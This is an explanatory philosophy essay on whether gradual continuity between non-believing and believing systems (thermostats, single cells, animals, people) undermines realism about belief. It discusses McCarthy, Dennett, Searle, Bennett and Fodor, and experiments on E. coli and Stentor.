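# Continuity between human, animal and artificial systems, and whether it undermines talk of real beliefs

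## The argument from continuity and the terms it uses

Adult humans clearly have beliefs, such as that the bus leaves at nine, and act on them, while pebbles clearly have none. Dogs, newborn babies, bacteria, thermostats and chess programs are harder to place, partly because small steps connect the easy cases to the hard ones. Every person grew from a single cell and descends from single-celled organisms, and neither history seems to contain a moment when belief began. Some people conclude that belief was never a real property of anything and that talk of it is at best convenient. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether this follows.

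### Belief, desire and content

A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and a desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Beliefs and desires together guide what a system does. ("System" is a neutral word for anything that might have such states, whether a person, a cell or a machine.) In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. If she thought the beer was in the garage, she would go there instead, and if she didn't want a beer, she would probably stay where she was.

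In everyday English, "belief" often suggests religious conviction or a hedge, as in "I believe it's on Tuesday". Philosophers use the word without implying either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as the belief that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time, so someone who believes there is beer in the fridge still believes it while asleep.

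The content of a belief or desire is what is believed or desired, such as that the cat is in the oak tree. People can take different attitudes to the same content. The cat's owner may fear that the cat is in the oak tree, while a neighbour believes it and a child hopes for it. If the cat is actually on the roof, the neighbour is mistaken, but the child has only failed to get what she wanted. The usual distinction between beliefs and desires is that a belief ought to match how things are, whereas a desire can go unmet without anyone being mistaken.

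A believer, finally, is a system that has beliefs at all.

### Borderline cases

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the relevant facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. If calculating his body mass index settles the question, he is not a borderline case, because she was unsure only for lack of information. By contrast, someone can measure a man who is 1.8 metres tall to the millimetre and still be unsure whether to call him tall.

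A word is vague if it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary, as "bald", "tall" and "child" do. Adding a middle category does not obviously remove the vagueness, because the new category may have no sharp boundary either. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can name the second at which it starts. Stipulating a boundary does not help much either. A legislature may have good reasons to define "child" as anyone under eighteen, but this gives the word a new meaning for a special purpose and does not show where childhood ends in the ordinary sense.

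Vague words give rise to sorites arguments, which move from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by many small, individually plausible steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs one on "child":

- A one-day-old human being is a child.
- If a human being is a child at *n* days old, that human being is still a child at *n* + 1 days old.
- So a human being 36,500 days old is a child.

The conclusion is false, since a person of that age is about a hundred years old. The first premise is true and the reasoning is valid, so the second premise ought to be false. But in standard logic, denying the second premise means accepting that for some number *n*, a person is a child at *n* days old and no longer a child one day later, which hardly anyone wants to accept. The rival theories of vagueness are largely different responses to this problem.

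### Three series

Here, a series is a sequence of systems or stages, each only slightly different from the next. Three such series seem to run from systems without beliefs to systems with beliefs.

The most familiar argument from continuity comes from evolution. Datta, in *The missing links of evolution*, retells a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Dawkins in which a woman holds her mother's hand, her mother holds her own mother's hand, and so on back through the generations. Each woman resembles her neighbours and belongs to the same species as they do, but the longer the line grows, the less the women at its ends resemble each other. Darwin (1871) had already considered such a series in *The Descent of Man*. He thought that if forms changed insensibly from an ape-like creature to present-day humans, nobody could fix the point at which to start using the term "man", and that this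 mattered very little. The same question about "believer" is harder to dismiss, because whether a creature has beliefs looks like a question about why it does what it does, while where "man" begins looks like a question of labelling.

Living species do not form such a series. A bacterium, a dog, a chimpanzee and a person are the present ends of separate lines of descent, and none is an ancestor of any other. Darwin granted that a great break separates humans from the apes, and attributed it to the extinction of the intermediate forms. Dawkins (1993) makes the same point with gulls. He says the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull do not interbreed where they meet, although a chain of interbreeding populations connects them around the world. In his account, they are unusual only because the intermediates, which are dead for most pairs of species, are still alive.

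Chimpanzees and people are connected by small steps only through a common ancestor, so tracing those steps means going back along one line of descent and forward along the other. A wide gap between living apes and living people is therefore no evidence of a sudden jump in the past. Nor does gradual evolution show that any particular living animal only just has beliefs, or only just lacks them. Researchers can test what chimpanzees can do, but they can't run experiments on the ancestors.

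The developmental series runs from a fertilised egg to an adult through the successive ages of one individual, and every stage actually occurs. It is also the hardest series to dismiss by saying that its two ends are different sorts of thing, since the adult is the same organism as the newborn.

In engineering, the gaps between systems contain machines that someone could build, whether or not anyone has. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a series of such machines. He starts with a thermostat, adds capacities, and finds no "magic moment" on the way to a system that really represents the world around it. A designer can make the steps as small as she likes, but a small change in parts may cause a large change in behaviour, as when one extra wire completes a circuit and turns on a whole machine. The steps therefore have to be small in the respects that matter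 to belief, and people who disagree about what belief is will disagree about which respects those are.

### The argument

The argument from continuity can now go in four steps.

1. A series of small differences links a system without beliefs to a system with beliefs.
2. No neighbouring pair in the series divides believers from non-believers.
3. If being a believer were a real property, it would divide some neighbouring pair.
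4. So being a believer is not a real property.

The argument from continuity uses the same kind of series as a sorites argument but draws a different conclusion. Taken all the way, sorites reasoning about "child" would lead to calling a centenarian a child, and the same reasoning about belief would lead to saying either that thermostats have beliefs or that people do not. The argument from continuity avoids both results by concluding that the problem lies in the property of belief itself. This is a form of anti-realism about belief, the view that belief is not a robustly real kind of state, though talk of beliefs may be useful or even true. The opposing view, realism about belief, is that some systems have beliefs as a matter of objective fact.

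The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 1 makes step 3 plausible, because a property that every member of the series had, or that none had, would not need to divide any pair.

Step 2 is appealing because it is hard to imagine a mother with no beliefs whose daughter had them. But "no neighbouring pair divides believers from non-believers" can mean either that nobody could ever identify such a pair or that no such pair exists, and the argument depends on the second, stronger claim. Our failure to find a boundary directly supports the first claim, but supports the second only with a further premise. Step 3 depends on a picture of what real properties are like. Dennett describes a kind of realist who treats whether a person has a certain belief like whether the person has a certain virus. If belief were like a viral infection, it would be natural to expect a first case, but it is much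 less clear that everything real is like that.

Four responses are open:

- One can look for a boundary and deny step 2, as the philosopher Donald Davidson in effect did when he argued that only creatures with language have beliefs.
- One can extend belief down the series until its simplest members have some too, so that step 1 fails for want of a system without beliefs.
- One can deny step 3 and accept real differences that have no sharp boundaries, as the difference between day and night seems to be.
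- Or one can accept the conclusion, much as Peter Unger once accepted that, strictly speaking, vague words such as "child" apply to nothing.

Philosophers do not always give just one of these responses. Marcus argues in *‘Belief’ and Belief* that human belief is a different state from animal belief because people understand the standards their beliefs have to meet, for instance that a false belief is defective. A dog can have false beliefs, but it has no grasp of falsehood. This difference in kind does not by itself establish a sharp boundary with a first member on one side, and Marcus leaves open which creatures are rational in his sense. Dennett combines two of the responses. He is willing to attribute beliefs to clams and thermostats, and he holds that the differences between a thermostat and a person are very great but still differences of degree, and that belief is nonetheless an objective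 phenomenon.

### Being a believer and holding a particular belief

"Does it really believe that?" can express doubt about whether something holds a particular belief or about whether it has beliefs at all. Dennett tells a story about a man in a bar who telephones a biologist to settle a bet and asks whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist says no, the man swears and hangs up. We might ask how he could really have believed that rabbits were birds, but nobody hearing the story doubts that he has beliefs. He presumably believed that he was on the telephone, for example. A clam raises the second doubt. We can predict that it will keep its shell shut by supposing that it believes there is danger nearby, but people hesitate to say that a clam believes anything.

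The argument from continuity is about whether something is a believer, which is a different question from whether it holds a particular belief. Evidence that a person neither clearly holds nor clearly lacks some belief does not bear directly on the argument, because that person may still be a clear case of a believer. Even if someone found a sharp line between believers and everything else, there would still be many borderline cases of particular beliefs among believers. Anything that holds a particular belief is a believer, which is why some philosophers have tried to show that a dog has no beliefs by arguing that we cannot accurately ascribe any particular belief to it.

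A borderline case of belief is also different from low confidence. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed may be in a definite state of mind.

### Three accounts of what a belief is

Representationalism is the view that to have a belief is to have an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. On this view, Sydney has something stored in her head that represents the beer as being in the fridge and helps cause her to go there. Representationalists disagree about whether such states resemble sentences, maps or something less familiar.

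According to dispositionalism, believing something means being disposed to act, infer and, on some versions, feel in a characteristic pattern. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, she is disposed to go there when she wants one, to conclude that she need not go to the shop, and to feel surprised if the shelf is empty. On this view, her inner workings matter only because they produce this pattern.

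Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted by ascribing that belief to it. Dennett's version relies on the intentional stance, his term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but he insists that whether its predictions are correct is an objective matter.

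The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary visitor, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He behaves in every way like his neighbours, but nobody knows what is inside him. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say, without knowing more, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist will treat his behaviour as evidence of that belief, perhaps excellent evidence, but will want to know what produces it.

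Representationalism need not yield a boundary between systems that have beliefs and those that don't. It may seem the account most likely to do so, because a stored representation is either there or not, while patterns of behaviour and success in prediction come in degrees. But Fred Dretske, a representationalist, required an integrated set of representations, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he considered it a matter of terminology exactly how rich the set must be. The choice of account does make a large difference for the simplest systems. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that, in much of the classic literature, only those who were dispositionalist enough about belief counted a thermostat as a literal believer.

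## A thermostat made steadily more complicated

Philosophers usually start the engineering series with a thermostat, largely because of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, and he listed the beliefs he had in mind.

### Three beliefs and a goal

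McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, each corresponding to a state of the device: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribes one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to the language of whoever is describing the thermostat.

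McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, because the machines of his day each had only a few, and which ones varied from machine to machine. He refuses to argue with the common kind of objection that nothing can have beliefs unless it can also reason, talk or feel. Taking the qualities separately lets him readily grant that a primitive machine has some of them while staying strict about each particular one.

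For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. Engineers understand thermostats without mentioning belief, so McCarthy claims only a modest benefit from ascribing beliefs to them, and he admits he defends doing so partly as a provocation.

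"The same information" is a loose standard, and McCarthy tightens it with criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. He writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. A good choice of *B* makes the machine's beliefs fairly consistent and includes some of their obvious consequences. New beliefs should come from observation, communication or inference, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two choices explain the behaviour equally well, he prefers the one that ascribes fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to stones. The thermostat meets these criteria because its beliefs come from a measurement, are consistent, and lead to actions that serve its goal. He finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, although a car is more complicated than a thermostat.

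McCarthy found this way of talking useful when the upstairs rooms of his house became too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. An engineer could describe this in terms of voltages and pipes, but people also distinguish between someone who has wrong information and someone who can't act on correct information.

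### The intentional stance and the lectern

Dennett arrives at the thermostat differently, by comparing ways of predicting what things will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

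Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores even the design. They work out which beliefs and desires a rational agent ought to have, given the thing's situation and purpose, and expect it to act on them. A chess player might reason that the computer won't take her knight because it can see that it would lose a rook. She is predicting its move without knowing anything about its program.

For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour someone could predict "reliably and voluminously" by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This definition risks counting everything as a believer. He imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

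Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance does not improve our predictions about it. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and chose a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

This defence works less well for the thermostat, because a heating engineer can predict one without the intentional stance. If belief depended on what the observer needed, the same device could be a believer for a householder but not for the engineer, a result Dennett calls intolerable. He answers that the patterns are there whether or not anyone has to use them. He imagines Martian physicists who could predict every human movement without ascribing beliefs and would still miss something real. This is a good answer for people, who can order the same shares or keep the same appointment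 in endlessly many physically different ways. But the thermostat's pattern is hardly more than "on when cold, off when warm", which the engineer already knows.

### Adding senses, facts and things to do

Dennett begins by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the boiler, and then withdraws most of them. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The device by itself supports only a skeleton of these beliefs: something, A, can be too F or too G, and doing K will make A more F. The letters are blanks, because an engineer could connect the same mechanism, unchanged, to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or to a speedometer and a throttle to regulate a train.

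He then improves the device. It gets an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It gets some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Finally, it gets more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

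The eye by itself already makes a large difference. Suppose that the device goes into its "too G" state, and so does K, when either its original sensor or its eye calls for it. Before the addition, all the following interpretations of that state worked equally well. The eye affects them differently:

- **The tank is too empty, and K opens the inlet valve.** The eye rules this out. If people near a full tank were shivering, the device would open the valve and flood the place.
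- **The train is too slow, and K opens the throttle.** This goes too, because the train would speed up whenever the passengers were cold.
- **The room is too dark, and K turns up the lamps.** People do not huddle and shiver for lack of light, so the eye would call for lamps at the wrong times.
- **The egg incubator is too cold, and K switches on its heater.** This one survives after a fashion. There are no people in an incubator, so the device would work as well as before, with an expensive part doing nothing.
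- **The room is too cold, and K lights the boiler.** This survives, and it is now the only interpretation on the list that gives the eye a job.

The eye also introduces a rival interpretation, that the state is about the people being too cold and not about the air. The bare thermostat gave nobody reason to consider this. If someone with a fever shivers in a warm room, the original sensor and the eye will give conflicting signals, and how the device responds is evidence for one interpretation over the other.

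These exclusions depend on the eye being fairly good. If it were a sealed unit that sent only a signal for "shivering", an engineer could replace it with a second float, and the tank would no longer be excluded. A general-purpose visual system is much harder to replace because the machinery behind it is built to process scenes with objects in them, which a float cannot supply. Dennett notes that such a system would require vast complications inside the device. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from the internal organisation the device needs to use a new sense.

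The other additions narrow the interpretation further. The ear lets people report the temperature in words, so the device's states have to fit what they say as well as how they look. The inference from "Winnipeg in December" to "probably cold" is good only for something that cools down when the weather does, which excludes the incubator if it is well insulated. Buying fuel makes sense only if K involves burning it. Checking the weather stripping has little point unless A is a space that loses heat through gaps around its doors and windows.

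Each of the device's states also gains more connections to the others. The "too cold" state can follow from a shiver, a remark or a date, and can lead to lighting the boiler or ordering oil. An acceptable interpretation has to make sense of all these connections at once. Dennett credits McCarthy with comparing this to deciphering a code, where a very short message may have several sensible readings but a long one almost never has more than one.

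Eventually, in Dennett's account, we reach a device that we can't imagine working in any other setting, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. Even then, its organisation doesn't determine which room its states are about, because an identical room next door would suit it just as well. Its states are about this room only because someone installed it here. He thinks the same is true of people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours only in ways its inhabitants cannot detect. If someone swapped you with your double there, you would never notice. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar because that is the one you are connected to. The thermostat's states are about its boiler for the same reason, though its connection is cruder.

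Dennett finds "no magic moment" in the series because every addition has the same kind of effect, which is to rule out some of the things the device's states could be about. Belief can't begin when only one interpretation is left, because in principle that never happens, even for us. It might begin when only one interpretation is practical, but there is no sharp boundary between practical and impractical interpretations.

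The content gradually becomes more specific along this series, though. Someone could accept every step and still deny that the bare thermostat has any content, or that narrowing down the interpretations of a machine ever makes it believe something.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle denies both. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy answered with the three beliefs, and Searle admired his courage.

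Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that any theory implying otherwise is therefore false. He acknowledges asserting this without argument, but he does argue that McCarthy's view would be fatal to a science of the mind. Such a science, on his account, is supposed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then so do most of the other machines in the room, and the theory can no longer explain that difference.

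Searle also insists that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must be intrinsic to the systems themselves. Otherwise, anyone could treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental. The property at stake is *intentionality*, the philosophical term for being about something, as beliefs and desires are. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thinks we talk this way because tools serve our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. The usual name for this is *as-if* intentionality. A person's belief that it is cold, by contrast, is about the cold regardless of how anyone else describes it.

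McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He excluded telephones and light switches because ascribing beliefs to these devices is not the best way for anyone to express what they know about them. He thought thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, and the child will understand how to make this happen.

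That answers the objection that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't meet the demand for an intrinsic difference, because whether a belief is the best way to express what someone knows depends partly on who that someone is. Most of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to a computer program, even when we have its full listing, likewise depend on the person ascribing them. For example, a simulation may be far too slow, or the listing too hard to follow. He says that all his reasons come down to limits on what we can find out and use.

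Dennett is better placed here, because he makes belief depend on how well the intentional stance would work, not on whether anyone needs it. Deciding to treat a hurricane as a believer does not make it one. He also rejects the contrast between real and as-if intentionality. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, was answering other critics, but his reply also applies to Searle. On that contrast, a real intentional system would respond appropriately to new circumstances as a matter of principle, and not because its mechanisms happened to be good enough. He thinks that no such system exists, human or otherwise, only better and worse approximations to it, just as there are no frictionless bearings. Although every bearing has some friction, an oiled bearing has less than a rusted one whoever is looking at them, so a difference of degree can still be a difference in the things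 themselves.

In his best-known argument, Searle imagines himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. He gets so good at it that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He then imagines the room inside a robot, where some of the symbols come from a television camera and others move the robot's limbs. The man inside doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols as before, so Searle concludes that senses and limbs add no intentionality. On this view, none of Dennett's thermostats has beliefs, however elaborate.

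But the man is only part of the robot. McCarthy maintains that, given certain other conditions, the process the man carries out could understand Chinese even if the man does not. The additions to the thermostat restrict how the whole device can fit into its surroundings, and someone shut inside it with a rule book is badly placed to judge that. Searle's refusal to ascribe beliefs to the simple thermostat seems quite reasonable. His claim that no amount of sensing and acting could make any difference is much harder to accept when it rests on what the man inside would fail to notice.

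Even if Searle is right, the question about gradual steps remains. He allows that a manufactured thing could think if it had the causal powers of a brain, and somebody might build up those powers a little at a time.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sides with Dennett but wants to exclude thermostats from the things that have beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires, when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. If our only reason were that we don't know the chemistry, belief would be a stopgap. He thinks the good reason is that talk of beliefs and desires can bring together episodes that no chemical explanation would group together. His *unity condition* therefore allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires only where they unify otherwise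 disparate episodes.

He describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Saying that the creature wants food and thinks there is some nearby would add nothing to this explanation.

A different animal gets food by running, swimming or climbing in response to various smells and sounds. No single stimulus or movement is common to every occasion, but each time the animal could do something that would get it food, and it did so. To allow for mistakes, Bennett says instead that the animal moves in a way that would probably get it food if its surroundings were what they resemble. Because we cannot describe the pattern without mentioning getting food, he thinks we are entitled to say that the animal wants food and has beliefs about how to get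 it.

As with the sea creature, one mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. Bennett grants that the thermostat has the bare skeleton of intentionality, since it does something because it "wants" a result and "thinks" that the action will bring it about. A vending machine lacks this skeleton, because it does nothing to get coins into itself. But Bennett denies that the skeleton is enough. He says that things meet the unity condition to different degrees, and some meet it too little to qualify.

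McCarthy has a partial answer. He points out that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. Ascribing these beliefs therefore unifies the behaviour of many different devices. But it adds nothing to the explanation of what any one thermostat does from day to day, and Bennett applies his test to that explanation.

Dennett's enriched thermostat eventually passes the test. A low reading, a shivering child, a complaint and a date in a Winnipeg winter have no stimulus in common, and lighting a boiler and telephoning an oil dealer are different movements. But the inputs are all signs that the room is too cold, or soon will be, and the actions are all ways of warming it. So Bennett can accept nearly everything Dennett says about the additions and still hold that the first machine in the series is not a believer and some later one is.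 He doesn't need a magic moment at which belief begins, either, since the unity increases a little with each new sense and each new kind of action.

Dennett doubts that the unity condition marks off real believers. He replies that another theorist could treat the unifying concept as inflated shorthand for a list of *tropisms*, which are fixed responses to particular stimuli. A patient opponent could write out the food-seeking animal's behaviour as "this smell, run; that sound, climb" and so on, and then claim that the list contains everything there is to explain. Bennett answers that if we say the animal wants food, we also expect behaviour we have not yet observed, such as digging, and that evolution or learning can justify the expectation. Dennett agrees and cannot see how this differs from his own view.

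His reply counts against using the unity condition to draw a sharp line, because nobody can say how long or open-ended the list must be. It does much less to support the claim that the thermostat has beliefs. The food-seeker's list is long enough to make shorthand useful, and we have some reason to think it continues. The thermostat's list has one entry, "below the setting, on; above it, off", and we have no reason to expect another.

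### Whether the thermostat believes a little

"The thermostat believes a little" might mean that it has very few beliefs. This is McCarthy's view, and he ascribes three full beliefs to it. The sentence might instead mean that the thermostat has states with so little content that they could equally be about water or trains. Dennett's enrichment argument comes closest to supporting this reading. Or the sentence might mean that the thermostat is a borderline case of a believer.

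None of these follows from the absence of a magic moment. If someone piles up sand one grain at a time, no single grain turns the sand into a heap, but nobody infers that the first grain was a small heap. Likewise, the series of machines could have no first believer even if the simplest machines have no beliefs.

Dennett's definition of a believer includes the thermostat, but only weakly, since a system that only switches on and off gives us little to predict "voluminously". Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention, and describes himself as "going along with the gag". McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. We would not need a number system to deal with empty sets or sets with one member, but the system is better for including them. That is a fair point about how to build a theory, but a theory of belief can include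 the thermostat as a limiting case without implying that it has a small share of what we have, just as counting 0 as a number does not imply that an empty basket contains a few apples.

Whether or not the thermostat believes anything, the enrichment argument therefore supports step 2 of the argument from continuity, that no neighbouring pair in the series divides believers from non-believers. Those who follow Bennett can keep the thermostat as the system without beliefs that step 1 requires. Those who follow Dennett and McCarthy have to start with something simpler, perhaps the lectern, and an engineer can fill in the steps from there to the thermostat too. She might begin with a strip of metal that bends when it gets warm, then let it close a switch, then connect the switch to a furnace. McCarthy is willing to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after somebody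 has cut its wires, because saying so may help whoever has to fix it. That reason doesn't apply to a strip that was never wired to anything, because there is nothing to fix.

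## Single-celled organisms

A paramecium is a single-celled pond creature that swims away from bright light. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, used it to answer a slippery slope objection. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) describes the objection as long-standing. The objection is that if people act as they do because of mental representations, it is hard to say why simpler creatures don't. Perhaps the paramecium avoids the light because it represents the light. If we allow that, we seem to have no good reason to deny that paper clips have representations too.

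Fodor replied in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986) that people can do something that paramecia cannot. For a representationalist, a creature without mental representations has no beliefs. So if every creature either has this ability or lacks it, Fodor's reply gives a reason to deny step 2 of the argument from continuity.

### Bright light and crumpled shirts

Fodor starts by distinguishing nomic from nonnomic properties. A property is *nomic* if things fall under some law of nature because they have it. The intensity of light is nomic, but being a crumpled shirt is not. A crumpled shirt obeys the law of gravity because of its mass, not because it is a crumpled shirt. Being a left shoe and being a certain distance from the Eiffel Tower are also nonnomic.

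Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, adds that crumpled shirts differ so much physically that a perfect detector for them would be surprising. If someone did build one, a law would connect crumpled shirts with the detector's signal, so being a crumpled shirt would be a nomic property after all.

Yet people do respond to crumpled shirts. A man sees one and gets out the iron because it is crumpled. Fodor found this puzzling, because no law connects crumpled shirts with ironing. He explained it in four steps:

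1. The shirt reflects light, and the nomic properties of that light cause certain states in the man's visual system.
2. Those states carry information about the light, which serves as the premises of a perceptual inference.
3. The conclusion of the inference represents the thing in front of him as a crumpled shirt.
4. A law can connect representing something as a crumpled shirt with ironing it, given his other mental states, such as wanting to look tidy.

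Someone who mistakes a crumpled pillowcase for a shirt will still get out the iron. Fodor called responding to nonnomic properties (those that don't figure in laws of nature) "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve".

Campbell takes this to be a test on which an organism has mental representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties. The paramecium fails because a law can connect the light's intensity directly with its swimming away, which leaves nothing for a representation to explain. Fodor admitted he was speculating when he said that everything paramecia do is like this. On his view, biologists could therefore discover that some cell has representations.

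Fodor also suggested three signs that a creature is responding to a nonnomic property, and the man with the iron shows all of them. He says "that shirt is crumpled". He reaches for the iron in front of crumpled shirts of many fabrics and colours, so his behaviour matches the presence of crumpled shirts better than it matches any particular pattern of light. Other creatures can see the same shirt and do nothing, because they don't know what he knows. The paramecium doesn't speak, its movements match the intensity of the light, and Fodor assumed that all paramecia react to light in the same way.

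### Objections to Fodor's test

Silvers finds the distinction provocative but argues that counterexamples leave the arguments for it inconclusive. Campbell attacks the test by asking how we know that a paramecium isn't responding to the sun. Being the sun is a nonnomic property, because another star with the same mass and brightness would affect the planets in the same way. Someone could claim that paramecia recognise the sun, and that one fleeing from a lamp has mistaken the lamp for the sun. The obvious reply is that the intensity of the light already explains everything the paramecium does.

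But the same reply works against Fodor's explanation of the ironing. In his own account, the nomic properties of the light cause the states of the man's visual system, those states cause his conclusion, and his conclusion causes him to iron. We can describe each step without mentioning that the thing in front of him is a crumpled shirt. Campbell gives the example of a man who sees a car accident and calls for help. The man would also call after seeing a convincing film stunt, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether the accident was real. If we can always replace explanations that cite nonnomic properties with explanations that don't, people fail the test too.

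Fodor expected this objection and said it was "loopy" to deny that we see shirts. He also pointed out that no single set of nomic properties is present every time the man irons. Campbell replies that if crumpled shirts, as such, reliably led to ironing, being a crumpled shirt would be a nomic property. He adds that the test is circular. Our best evidence that the man responds to shirts as shirts is that he represents them that way, as when he says "that shirt is crumpled", so we would have to know which creatures have representations before we could use the test to find out.

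I think the circularity objection succeeds against the test, but Fodor's second sign still picks out a real difference.

The description "crumpled shirt" covers countless patterns of light that have little else in common, and all of them lead the man to iron the shirt. Similarly, the varied movements of Bennett's animal made sense only as ways of getting food. For the paramecium, the simple description "bright light" covers every case. But a creature can respond alike to a few different stimuli, many, or an open-ended range, so the difference between the paramecium and the man can grow by small steps and does not give Fodor a boundary between them.

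### How *E. coli* follows a chemical

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments. When they all turn one way, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which typically lasts about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which points it in a more or less random direction. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so runs towards the nutrient last longer. It therefore drifts gradually towards the source, even though it can't steer.

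To do this, it has to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Receptors on its surface bind a nutrient such as the amino acid aspartate, and this makes an enzyme inside the cell less active. The enzyme normally triggers tumbling through a small protein that travels to the motors, so more aspartate means fewer tumbles.

Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the first enzyme back to its usual activity. Because this takes time, the number of methyl groups reflects the recent concentration of aspartate, while the amount of bound aspartate reflects the current one. The two have opposite effects on the first enzyme, so its activity depends on the difference between them. If the concentration stops rising, the cell soon tumbles at its normal rate again, even if aspartate is plentiful.

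The bacterium thus has a memory, but only of a chemical's concentration, which is a nomic property, meaning one that figures in laws of nature. It also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because they bind to the same receptors as chemicals it can use.

### *Stentor* and repeated irritation

Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained the behaviour of single-celled organisms as tropisms, such as movement towards or away from light. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings instead looked for inner mechanisms that animals might share in more elaborate form. He reported that *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to algae, changes its response when something keeps irritating it. It bends away, alters how its cilia (the tiny hairs that sweep in food) beat, contracts,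 and finally lets go and swims off.

Two researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967, but they used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the work with the original species. They put the cells in a drop of water under a microscope, used a glass needle to release pulses of tiny plastic beads near them, and made 57 video recordings.

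Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the group as a whole showed a clear order. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first. In 40 of the 44 cases where a cell both contracted and showed one of the milder responses, the milder response came first. If the cells had no preferred order, the milder response would have come first in about 22 cases.

After each contraction, a cell seemed to have about a 50% chance of letting go, regardless of how many times it had contracted before. At that rate, about one in eight would still be attached after three contractions.

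In the experiment, the researchers decided when to release each pulse by watching the cell, so they could not match particular responses to particular pulses. The bead solution also contained sodium azide, and the cells may have been reacting to its build-up.

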